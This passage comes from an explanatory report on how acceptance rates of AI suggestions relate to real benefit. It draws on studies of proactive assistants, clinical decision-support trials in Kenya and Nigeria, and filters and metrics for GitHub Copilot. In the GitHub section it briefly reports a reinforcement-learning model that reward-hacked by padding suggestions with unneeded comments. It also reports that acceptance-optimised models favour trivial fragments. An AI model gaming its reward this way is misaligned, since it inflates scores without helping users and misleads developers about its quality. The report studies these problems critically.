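Students could also click "accept", which added a suggestion to the chat so that they could ask about it, or "delete". They clicked "accept" 69 times and "delete" 6 times, which would be an acceptance rate of 92%. But they rarely used either button, and some found them unnecessary or distracting. The rate leaves out every suggestion that students ignored or copied without clicking "accept".

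Timing alone can't explain the persistent version's poor reception, because the researchers also increased the number of suggestions and removed some of the prompts that guided the model, which may have made its suggestions less relevant. Comparing the standard and preview versions is a better test of presentation, because they differed only in the preview feature. Students with the preview requested extra suggestions more often (2.9 times on average, compared with 1.7), but this difference wasn't significant either. With so few students in each group, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

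When students explained why they disliked proactive suggestions, they complained about relevance and never mentioned correctness. The researchers think this may be because the tasks were limited in scope. The students may also have failed to notice the mistakes.

### Help that players and pupils didn't ask for

People can object to unrequested help even when they value its content. Li, Maram and colleagues (*Oops, Not Now*, 2026) gave ten people with computer science degrees an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default, the helper commented every time a player added a new link to the board. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned it.

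Four players said the interruptions were a problem. One said the helper was "telling me the answer before I asked it", and another said it gave feedback on changes they hadn't finished making. Several of the same players liked its explanations when they asked for them. The researchers conclude that players objected to receiving help unasked, and rarely to its content.

But the content also had problems. Three players found the answers generic or repetitive, and one read a message about a piece they had already removed from the board. That message may have been right when the helper began writing it and wrong by the time the player read it, so a delay can reduce accuracy as well as acceptance. The study also compared the helper with a tool that displayed other players' solutions, which differed in far more than timing, rather than with a version of the helper that waited for questions.

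The players' motives also matter. They were solving puzzles for enjoyment, and some felt that unrequested help spoiled the fun. A programmer with a deadline may be happier to get the answer early.

Help can come too late as well as too early. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of proactive chatbot support, 16 participants described a mismatch between when they expected help and when it came. Several found late or missing help stressful. One was more relaxed in a session with more dependable support, saying "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". Feeling relaxed is pleasant, but it could also be an early sign of relying on the assistant to notice problems.

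Students' stated preferences suggest that the middle of a task can be the right time to help. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 secondary school students in China about AI tutors for mathematics. Of these, 73.7% said they most wanted help when they were stuck midway through a problem, and 23.0% when they were distracted.

| Preferred response | Students |
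|---|---|
| Small hints first, then gradually more help | 52.4% |
| Help only on request | 24.2% |
| Proactive reminders or assistance | 20.3% |
| No proactive intervention at all | 3.0% |

These answers are consistent with the interruption experiments, because a student who is stuck has already stopped making progress. An interruption disrupts little either between tasks or when a student is stuck on one, but help is far more useful when the student is stuck. An assistant that waited for the student to finish the problem would miss the moment when most students wanted help.

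To recognise that moment, the tutor has to observe the student. Of the surveyed students, 74.5% would let it use their problem-solving steps and 55.2% would let it use how long they had been stuck, but only 34.8% would let it track whether they were paying attention. A tutor could therefore time its hints mainly from the student's work. All these figures come from students' answers about a hypothetical tutor, and they might respond differently to real hints in the middle of their homework.

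### How much help to offer and how to word it

People may reject a well-timed intervention because the assistant mentions a problem without helping to solve it, or solves it without permission. *HALO* (2026), an evaluation of proactive agents, examined 991 well-timed interventions that were rejected. Of the 623 that were only reminders, 329 (53%) did too little. Of the 312 in which the agent carried out an action, 238 (76%) did too much.

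An insufficient reminder doesn't always need to be replaced with more intrusive help. For 229 of the 329 insufficient reminders, another AI model had produced an acceptable reminder in the same situation. In one household example, the acceptable reminder told the person not to pry at a panel and explained how to get someone to come, while the insufficient one suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact. Both came at the same moment and in the same form, so the difference was in the quality of the advice.

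Designers can also leave more of the decision to the user. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an assistant that starts a conversation about what a person sees in a content feed. It waits until the person has scrolled past about 20 items, then makes an observation such as "Your feed is 70% food" instead of telling them to diversify. It offers options but changes nothing until the person clicks, and then it replaces only 20–30% of the items at a time.

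People rated this approach 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability. The study detected no difference between how much in control they felt and how much in control people felt when they started the conversation themselves (p = 0.51). Because the assistant used all these design choices together, the rating doesn't show whether the wording, the delay or the gradual changes mattered most. The rating also applies to the assistant as a whole and doesn't measure how often people took its suggestions.

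### Which comparisons held accuracy constant

To show that timing alone changes acceptance, researchers have to keep the help the same and record whether people take it. The laboratory experiments on timing kept the help the same, but the studies of AI assistants came closer to recording acceptance.

| Comparison | Was accuracy constant? | What people's responses measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-task and between tasks (Bailey and Konstan) | Yes, the interruptions were the same | Errors, time, annoyance and anxiety |
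| Good, bad and random moments (Adamczyk and Bailey) | Probably, the interruptions were of the same kind | Mainly annoyance and other ratings |
| Commits and declined edits (Kuo and colleagues) | No, the offers had different content | Whether developers opened the chat |
| Standard and persistent versions (*Need Help?*) | Not necessarily, the model was the same but its prompts differed | Preference, opening and copying |
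| Standard and preview versions (*Need Help?*) | Yes, apart from chance variation | Preference and use of suggestions |
| Old and new Chrome warnings (Felt and colleagues) | Yes, random assignment gave both designs similar warnings | Whether people heeded the warning |

The evidence that presentation affects acceptance is stronger than the evidence that timing does, because the Chrome test recorded what people did. The timing experiments show that mid-task interruptions annoy people and lead to mistakes. People probably also accept fewer interventions mid-task, but the experiments don't show how many fewer.

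A software company could fill this gap with a small change to an existing assistant. The assistant would randomly show each suggestion either immediately or at the next commit. The company would then compare how many suggestions developers adopted in each group, counting correct and incorrect ones separately. If a developer had already fixed the problem before the commit, the company would still have to count that suggestion, because leaving it out would make waiting look better than it was.

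*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) studies timing with simulated users and treats frequent requests from these users for more context as a sign that the assistant spoke too early.

### Personal agents that act between conversations

Developers of consumer products now face the same choices about timing on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Meta launched personal AI agents in September 2026. OpenAI's Dots can monitor a person's work across connected apps, suggest next steps or complete them, and ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Between conversations, they can review those apps and run scheduled checks with read-only access (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). Meta's Muse is a free app and chatbot that answers questions and helps people buy things (Hutchinson, 2026,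 *Meta launches Muse personal AI*).

Neither company appears to have published how often people accept, dismiss or undo what these agents offer. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a generally positive reception for Dots, which OpenAI opened to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. That suggests people approve of Dots, but it doesn't show how often they accept what it offers.

Acceptance rates for such agents will also need careful definition. Researchers usually count a code comment as overridden if the programmer ignores it, because the code stays as it was. But if someone ignores a step that an agent has already completed, the agent's change stays in place, and a log might count it as accepted.

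Suppose an agent proposes 100 steps and its user approves 60 of them, an acceptance rate of 60%. If the agent instead completes all 100 and the user notices and undoes only 15, the rate rises to 85%, although the steps are the same. The other 25 steps that the user would have refused now count as accepted. A company could estimate the number of such steps by randomly selecting some of the low-risk steps the agent would normally complete without asking, and having it ask for approval before completing them.

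## Whether more acceptance produces better results

Better timing and clearer messages can raise acceptance without making people better off. In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing an alert that was very hard for doctors to override. It warned against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed.

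### An alert that was hard to override

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists followed the hospital's existing practice of phoning clinicians who ordered an antibiotic together with a second drug. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent one kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

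The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they applied the same test to orders that would have triggered the alert.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

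Clinicians reordered after 43% of the blocking alerts, about half as often as the control group's 86%. Strom and Schinnar describe the clinicians who got blocking alerts as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in odds (the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't).

The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group would be ethical. About six months into the trial, the board ended the study because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

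The four delays would normally have counted as successes, because the clinician hadn't reordered the drug. They affected four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed these harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled.

The ten-minute measure may also have counted some good responses as failures. If a patient was already taking the antibiotic, the alert instructed the clinician to stop it so that the warfarin order could go through. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders after a blocking alert were for warfarin. Some of those clinicians may have stopped the antibiotic as instructed and then ordered warfarin again. In the control group, if a pharmacist persuaded a doctor to change the order an hour later, the measure probably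 wouldn't have counted the change.

Even with an alert this forceful, clinicians gave the response the researchers wanted less and less often after the first three months, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

### Advice on request in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to review a clinician's notes and suggest improvements. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for this advice.

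*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports 21.7% across the 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% during those months, so the 60% may describe a later period. Both figures measure how often clinicians requested advice, not how often they followed it. The mixed-methods evaluation also warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice.

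Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases and rated the advice good or outstanding in 85 and neutral in 14. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess. The reviewers found no unsafe advice, but they saw many cases where clinicians had ignored correct, practical advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, less reassuring review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The panel also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). At that rate, Penda's staff should have found about eight such visits in their sample, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

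Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall, but the difference may not mean that they accepted bad advice more readily than good, because some of the harmful steps could have been in their own notes already. In another 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk to the patient that had been in the clinician's first notes. The tool therefore seems to have helped in some visits and harmed in others, and pushing clinicians to follow all of its advice could have increased both the benefit and the harm.

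### Choosing when to interrupt and for what

In January 2025 Penda released a second version that checks notes automatically and shows one of three signals.

| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing |

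Clinicians can go ahead with their plan after acknowledging a red alert, so it is much easier to override than the alert in Philadelphia.

Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. A check in the middle of typing would come too early, because the clinician might be about to add whatever was missing. Penda settled on running the check when a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another. This is a boundary between steps, like the good moments for interruption in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment.

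An early fault shows how much such details matter. When a clinician stopped typing to acknowledge a red alert about an earlier section, the software treated the current section as finished and checked the incomplete notes, which could trigger a series of further red alerts.

Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. It chose missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, because clinicians need them to select tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, missing details in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more documentation than clinicians were used to. Penda therefore made the threshold more lenient, accepting lower recall to protect clinicians' attention, as OpenAI's engineers did for users of their code reviewer.

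Clinicians' behaviour led to two further changes. Early testers kept waiting in case an alert was about to appear, so Penda added a green tick to show that the check had finished. When the tool slowed in busy clinics, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

### Persuading clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran the same checks and recorded the results without displaying them. Researchers could therefore see how often clinicians fixed a problem without an alert, which an ordinary acceptance log can't show.

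Penda's main indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at its last check. In the first weeks it was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good and concluded that clinicians needed to act on more of them.

From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians and shared examples of alerts that had improved care. Managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers', and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. But the least responsive clinicians got worse again towards the end.

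An infant's death early in the rollout shows what can be at stake when clinicians miss or ignore an alert. The infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the software generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts weren't reliably visible at the time.

Still, a lower left-in-red rate doesn't prove better care. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment, but sometimes adding a sentence to the notes is enough. Clinicians who know managers are comparing their rates also have a reason to clear alerts when the software is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

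Korom and colleagues checked the signals against independent physicians' ratings of the same visits. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the treatment section stayed red, 54.0% where it stayed yellow and 33.6% where it was green, so the signals were informative about treatment. But about a third of the visits left in red had no treatment error, so some of those overrides were probably appropriate. The error rate in green visits also meant that clinicians couldn't treat green as proof that the plan was sound. The colour had no clear relationship to errors in deciding which tests to order.

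### Fewer errors in the medical records

The full study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had seen AI Consult's advice. The table compares the reduction in errors before and during Penda's campaign.

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
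| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The February reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were not statistically significant. During the campaign, clinicians with AI Consult made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

Diagnosis and treatment improved more when clinicians acted on more alerts, as we would expect if accepting good advice leads to better decisions. But Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, so the campaign may not explain all of the extra improvement. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap.

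Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Some clinicians with AI Consult may have only learned what to write to avoid an alert. If they were making fewer mistakes, an acceptance rate would not measure that benefit, because no alert appears when a clinician gets something right the first time.

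The results for patients were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded. Visits in the AI group also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Patients' behaviour could also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that judged its prescribing by whether patients went elsewhere could therefore encourage unnecessary drugs.

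OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped to analyse the results. OpenAI also makes GPT-4o, the model that AI Consult uses. Almost all the evidence of benefit came from written records, which the tool was designed to improve.

### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a trial designed to measure whether patients recovered. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

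Two news reports on the same trial gave very different impressions of its result. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave rates of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, which suggests a slight increase.

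| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 | 94 |
| Crude failure rate | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The crude odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, a 23% reduction in odds is almost the same as a 23% reduction in risk, unlike in the Philadelphia trial. But the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, and neither the crude nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant.

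Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why adjustment reversed the direction of the result. A likely reason is that they randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the unadjusted comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

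Two imaginary clinics show how this can happen. Suppose that an AI tool reduces treatment failures by a quarter at both.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The combined rate is higher with the AI only because more of the patients in the AI group went to the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate for Penda's trial, but a headline about a 23% decrease omits its uncertainty.

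Using a model, the researchers estimated about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. NPR reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and rated the clinicians' decisions. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for both diagnosis and treatment plans. But the trial found no significant improvement in several specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever or diagnosing high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small.

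The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on whether following part of the advice counts.

The panel of physicians judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified. It judged 716 responses unjustified, and clinicians had ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it. The panel may have thought that many clinicians made one recommended change but left out another that mattered. If so, fuller acceptance of good advice could have improved care, and the trial may have underestimated what the tool could achieve.

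Even perfect acceptance might not have changed the main result much. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better without treatment, so a patient can recover after a poor decision. Some benefits, such as better control of blood pressure, also take much longer than 14 days to appear.

In the trial, the AI cost about four US cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with it after adjustment. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

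### When physicians examine the same patients

A study in Nigeria suggests that reviewers who read only the records may overestimate how much AI advice helps. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician separately examined and treated the patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

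The tool did well by the usual signs of acceptance. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced that by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out slightly fewer needed medicines but included more tests the physicians thought were useless.

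Laboratory results were mixed too. After reading the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. They missed about as many patients with these conditions as before.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. For tests and prescriptions, the recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. If they had followed more of the recommendations, more plans would probably have changed without improving much. The combined formula for an intervention's value gives the same result when people accept good and bad advice equally.

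Abaluck and colleagues also asked more senior doctors at a teaching hospital to review the records of 59 patients, chosen because the physicians who examined them had seen a large potential harm or a large change between the two plans. The senior doctors found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after the AI's advice. The examining physicians found a reduction of about 4 points for the same patients, which was not significant.

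The physician in the clinic might have learned something the health worker never asked about, which neither the language model nor someone reading the health worker's notes could have known. This is a reason for caution about both Kenyan studies, since their ratings of diagnosis and treatment came from records. But the senior doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and more experienced doctors may better understand its long-term dangers.

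The health workers also knew that their plans wouldn't affect the patient's treatment. They might have examined the advice more carefully if they had been responsible for the outcome.

### Explanations that make advice more convincing

An explanation might help people tell good advice from bad, but it might also just make them more willing to accept advice. In a 2021 experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

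Research with language models has found a similar problem. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. The AI's written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are in percentage points, the explanations help laypeople overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

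In a study led by Orson Xu, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu thinks experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as evidence in itself.

Explanations can also make specialists more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists made better diagnoses when they saw an AI's prediction with an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The benefit didn't depend on their self-reported experience with the magnified skin images used for diagnosis. But they were all specialists, so the range of experience was much narrower than in Xu's study.

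### Making people think before they accept

Another way to help people reject bad advice is to make them think about the problem before they rely on the AI. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that do this, known as cognitive forcing, such as having people give their own answer before they see the AI's. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chose among them by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones. In Tao and colleagues' classroom experiment, writing reasons had a similar benefit for students who judged a language model's suggestions.

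People in Xu's study were also more likely to defer to the AI's diagnosis if they saw it before forming their own. This was true even of physicians, especially when the AI also gave an explanation. Physicians' resistance to bad advice therefore seems to depend partly on having reached their own view first.

But thinking first isn't enough if people lack the knowledge to judge the advice. Health workers in Nigeria wrote a complete plan before they saw the AI's comments, and were still little better than chance at choosing which ones to follow. They may have needed more training, a physician to consult or an AI that gave better advice.

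Whether accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes more effort also matters. Tao and colleagues required a reason for either choice. The alert in Philadelphia mostly added work for clinicians who wanted to keep their order, which pushed them to give up the drug whether or not the patient needed it. A hospital could instead ask for a short reason for either choice, but only for its most serious alerts. One of Penda's clinical officers told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time for writing reasons.

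## What happens when a system learns from acceptance

Every response to a suggestion leaves a record, so a company can train a model to predict acceptance without paying anyone to judge correctness. The simplest use of such a model is to hide suggestions that people will probably reject. This filter can raise the acceptance rate considerably without changing the suggestions themselves, whereas the chatbots trained on approval, described earlier, learned to say different things.

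### Hiding suggestions that programmers would probably reject

Mozannar and colleagues built such a filter from the records of 535 Copilot users described earlier. The model's inputs included the code, the suggestion and its length, Copilot's confidence and the programmer's last five actions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model scored the accepted one higher about 78% of the time, even for programmers whose records it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy was 81%, but programmers rejected about four in five suggestions, so a model that always predicted rejection would have been nearly as accurate.

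The researchers replayed old records to see what the filter would have hidden. The table shows two settings, scaled to 100 suggestions.

| | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 0 | 25.3 | 52.9 |
| Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | – | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Suggestions still shown | 100 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Accepted suggestions hidden | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
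| Accepted suggestions still shown | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

Mozannar and colleagues estimate an acceptance rate of 45.6% with the strict filter, which they expect to be an overestimate. Without the filter, programmers accept 22.5 of every 100 suggestions shown. The formula reduces that number by 4.6%, to about 21.5. But the filter hides 4.6 of those 22.5 accepted suggestions, about a fifth, which leaves 17.9. With either number, the acceptance rate rises sharply even though no suggestion has improved and programmers accept fewer of them.

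The filter may still be worth using. In the earlier example, checking a suggestion took 5 seconds and accepting one saved 20 seconds of writing. With those times, the strict filter spares programmers about 265 seconds of checking per 100 suggestions and adds 92 seconds of writing. It would waste time overall only if the accepted suggestions it hid would have saved more than about 57 seconds each. Some long functions would save that much, but a model that predicts only acceptance can't identify them.

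GitHub has put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. According to Mozannar and colleagues, GitHub has shown that similar filters raise acceptance, but only a study with users could show whether programmers get more done.

A filter also removes the evidence that could correct it, because nobody responds to a suggestion they never see. Suppose a programmer rejects 30 suggestions in a row while learning an unfamiliar library. The model predicts another rejection and hides the next suggestion, so nobody learns whether the programmer would now have accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut for viewing hidden suggestions, which would help programmers who suspect they are missing something.

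### Why choosing for acceptance can favour fragments

A company can also use predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short suggestions. If each line of a five-line function independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the first line alone has a 90% chance of acceptance, but the whole function has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵). A system that maximises acceptance would therefore offer the function one line at a time, and the programmer would have to check five suggestions instead of one.

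To test this, the researchers trained a simpler acceptance model and took 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off after its first token (a short piece of text such as a word or bracket), after its second, and so on to the end. Every fragment was correct up to the point where it was cut, but the complete solution was the most useful choice.

When the prompt contained only the problem description, the model's top-rated fragments varied in length, with no clear bias toward short ones. When the prompt also contained the first few lines of code, the top-rated fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token. Checking correctness would not have revealed this bias toward short fragments, because precision was 100% whichever fragment the model chose.

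The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and no programmer saw the fragments. The preference also may not hold for every acceptance model, since the researchers' filter rated some single-character suggestions among the most likely to be rejected.

### How GitHub changed what it measures

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem in the real product. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that developers accept and keep.

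The two measures can favour different suggestions. If the five-line function has 150 characters, showing all of it adds an average of about 89 characters to the program (59% of 150). Showing only the first line, which has 30 characters and a higher acceptance rate, adds an average of 27 (90% of 30).

Rewarding longer suggestions can cause the opposite problem. GitHub trained a new model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. An early version produced overlong suggestions with too many comments. GitHub calls this "reward hacking", meaning the model scored well without being more useful. GitHub then added penalties for unnecessary comments. It doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, but comments are an easy way to add length because they can't break the program.

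Retained text can also be wrong, since developers keep bugs they don't notice. GitHub therefore checks correctness separately by inserting suggestions into real projects and running the projects' tests. Another AI model scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub's own developers also try each new version before the company tests it on a sample of users.

Users accepted and kept 20% more characters with the new model, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. Suggestions also appeared with 35% less delay, so some of the extra acceptance may have come from speed rather than better suggestions.

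In another post, GitHub reports results for a Copilot feature that predicts a developer's next edit. The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
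| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Before the May release, developers had complained of too many suggestions. After it, they saw almost a fifth fewer and accepted about as many as before. They had fewer distractions, but the 23% rise in the acceptance rate doesn't show that the suggestions improved. The whole rise could be explained by showing fewer suggestions that developers would have rejected. After the November release, the acceptance rate rose by more than a quarter, but developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total.

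GitHub didn't train this feature simply to maximise acceptance. It first tried to teach the model from finished code changes, but these contained almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. It then recorded volunteers editing code, and later used a large AI model to grade the suggestions for correctness and readability. Acceptance still affects which version GitHub releases, because it is one of the measures in the final user tests.

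GitHub is also exploring a version that interrupts developers less if they often dismiss or ignore its suggestions. This would please developers who want fewer interruptions, but it could also hide useful corrections from those who dismiss them too quickly.

### Filters that could learn doctors' neglect

A hospital could train the same kind of filter on its medication alerts and hide those that doctors usually override. Whether this is safe depends on why doctors override them. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode incorrect alerts far more often than correct ones. A model could learn something useful from that difference, but its training examples of alerts to hide would also include the 15 correct alerts that doctors overrode.

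Doctors at the Alabama hospital overrode nearly every allergy alert. If the hospital hid every type of alert with an override rate above 95%, it would hide the warnings about life-threatening reactions too.

A filter trained on those overrides would also give little weight to the patient's earlier doses, because those doses hardly affected what the doctors did. A simple rule based on earlier doses would be safer than a model trained on the doctors' responses.

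Suppose the second imaginary hospital, whose clinicians accepted correct and incorrect alerts equally often, adds a filter that hides the half of its alerts with the lowest predicted acceptance. If the features that predict acceptance, such as which doctor is on duty, are unrelated to correctness, the filter will hide about 50 of the 100 correct alerts.

A model could also learn to hide reminders from doctors who receive many. The New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders as the number per visit rose, so a model that used that number as an input might hide more reminders from doctors whose patients needed the most care.

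Sometimes it isn't clear whether a filter has learned to hide warnings that people were right to dismiss or ones they neglected. At Sanford Health, a filter would learn to hide the genetic warning about painkillers for patients who had recently taken one, but it's impossible to tell from the records whether those patients tolerated the drug.

A hospital can reduce these risks by training the filter on reviewers' judgements instead of doctors' responses. It could still use predicted overrides to decide which types of alert reviewers should examine first. An alert that doctors almost always override may need removing, or it may be a serious warning that they have stopped reading.

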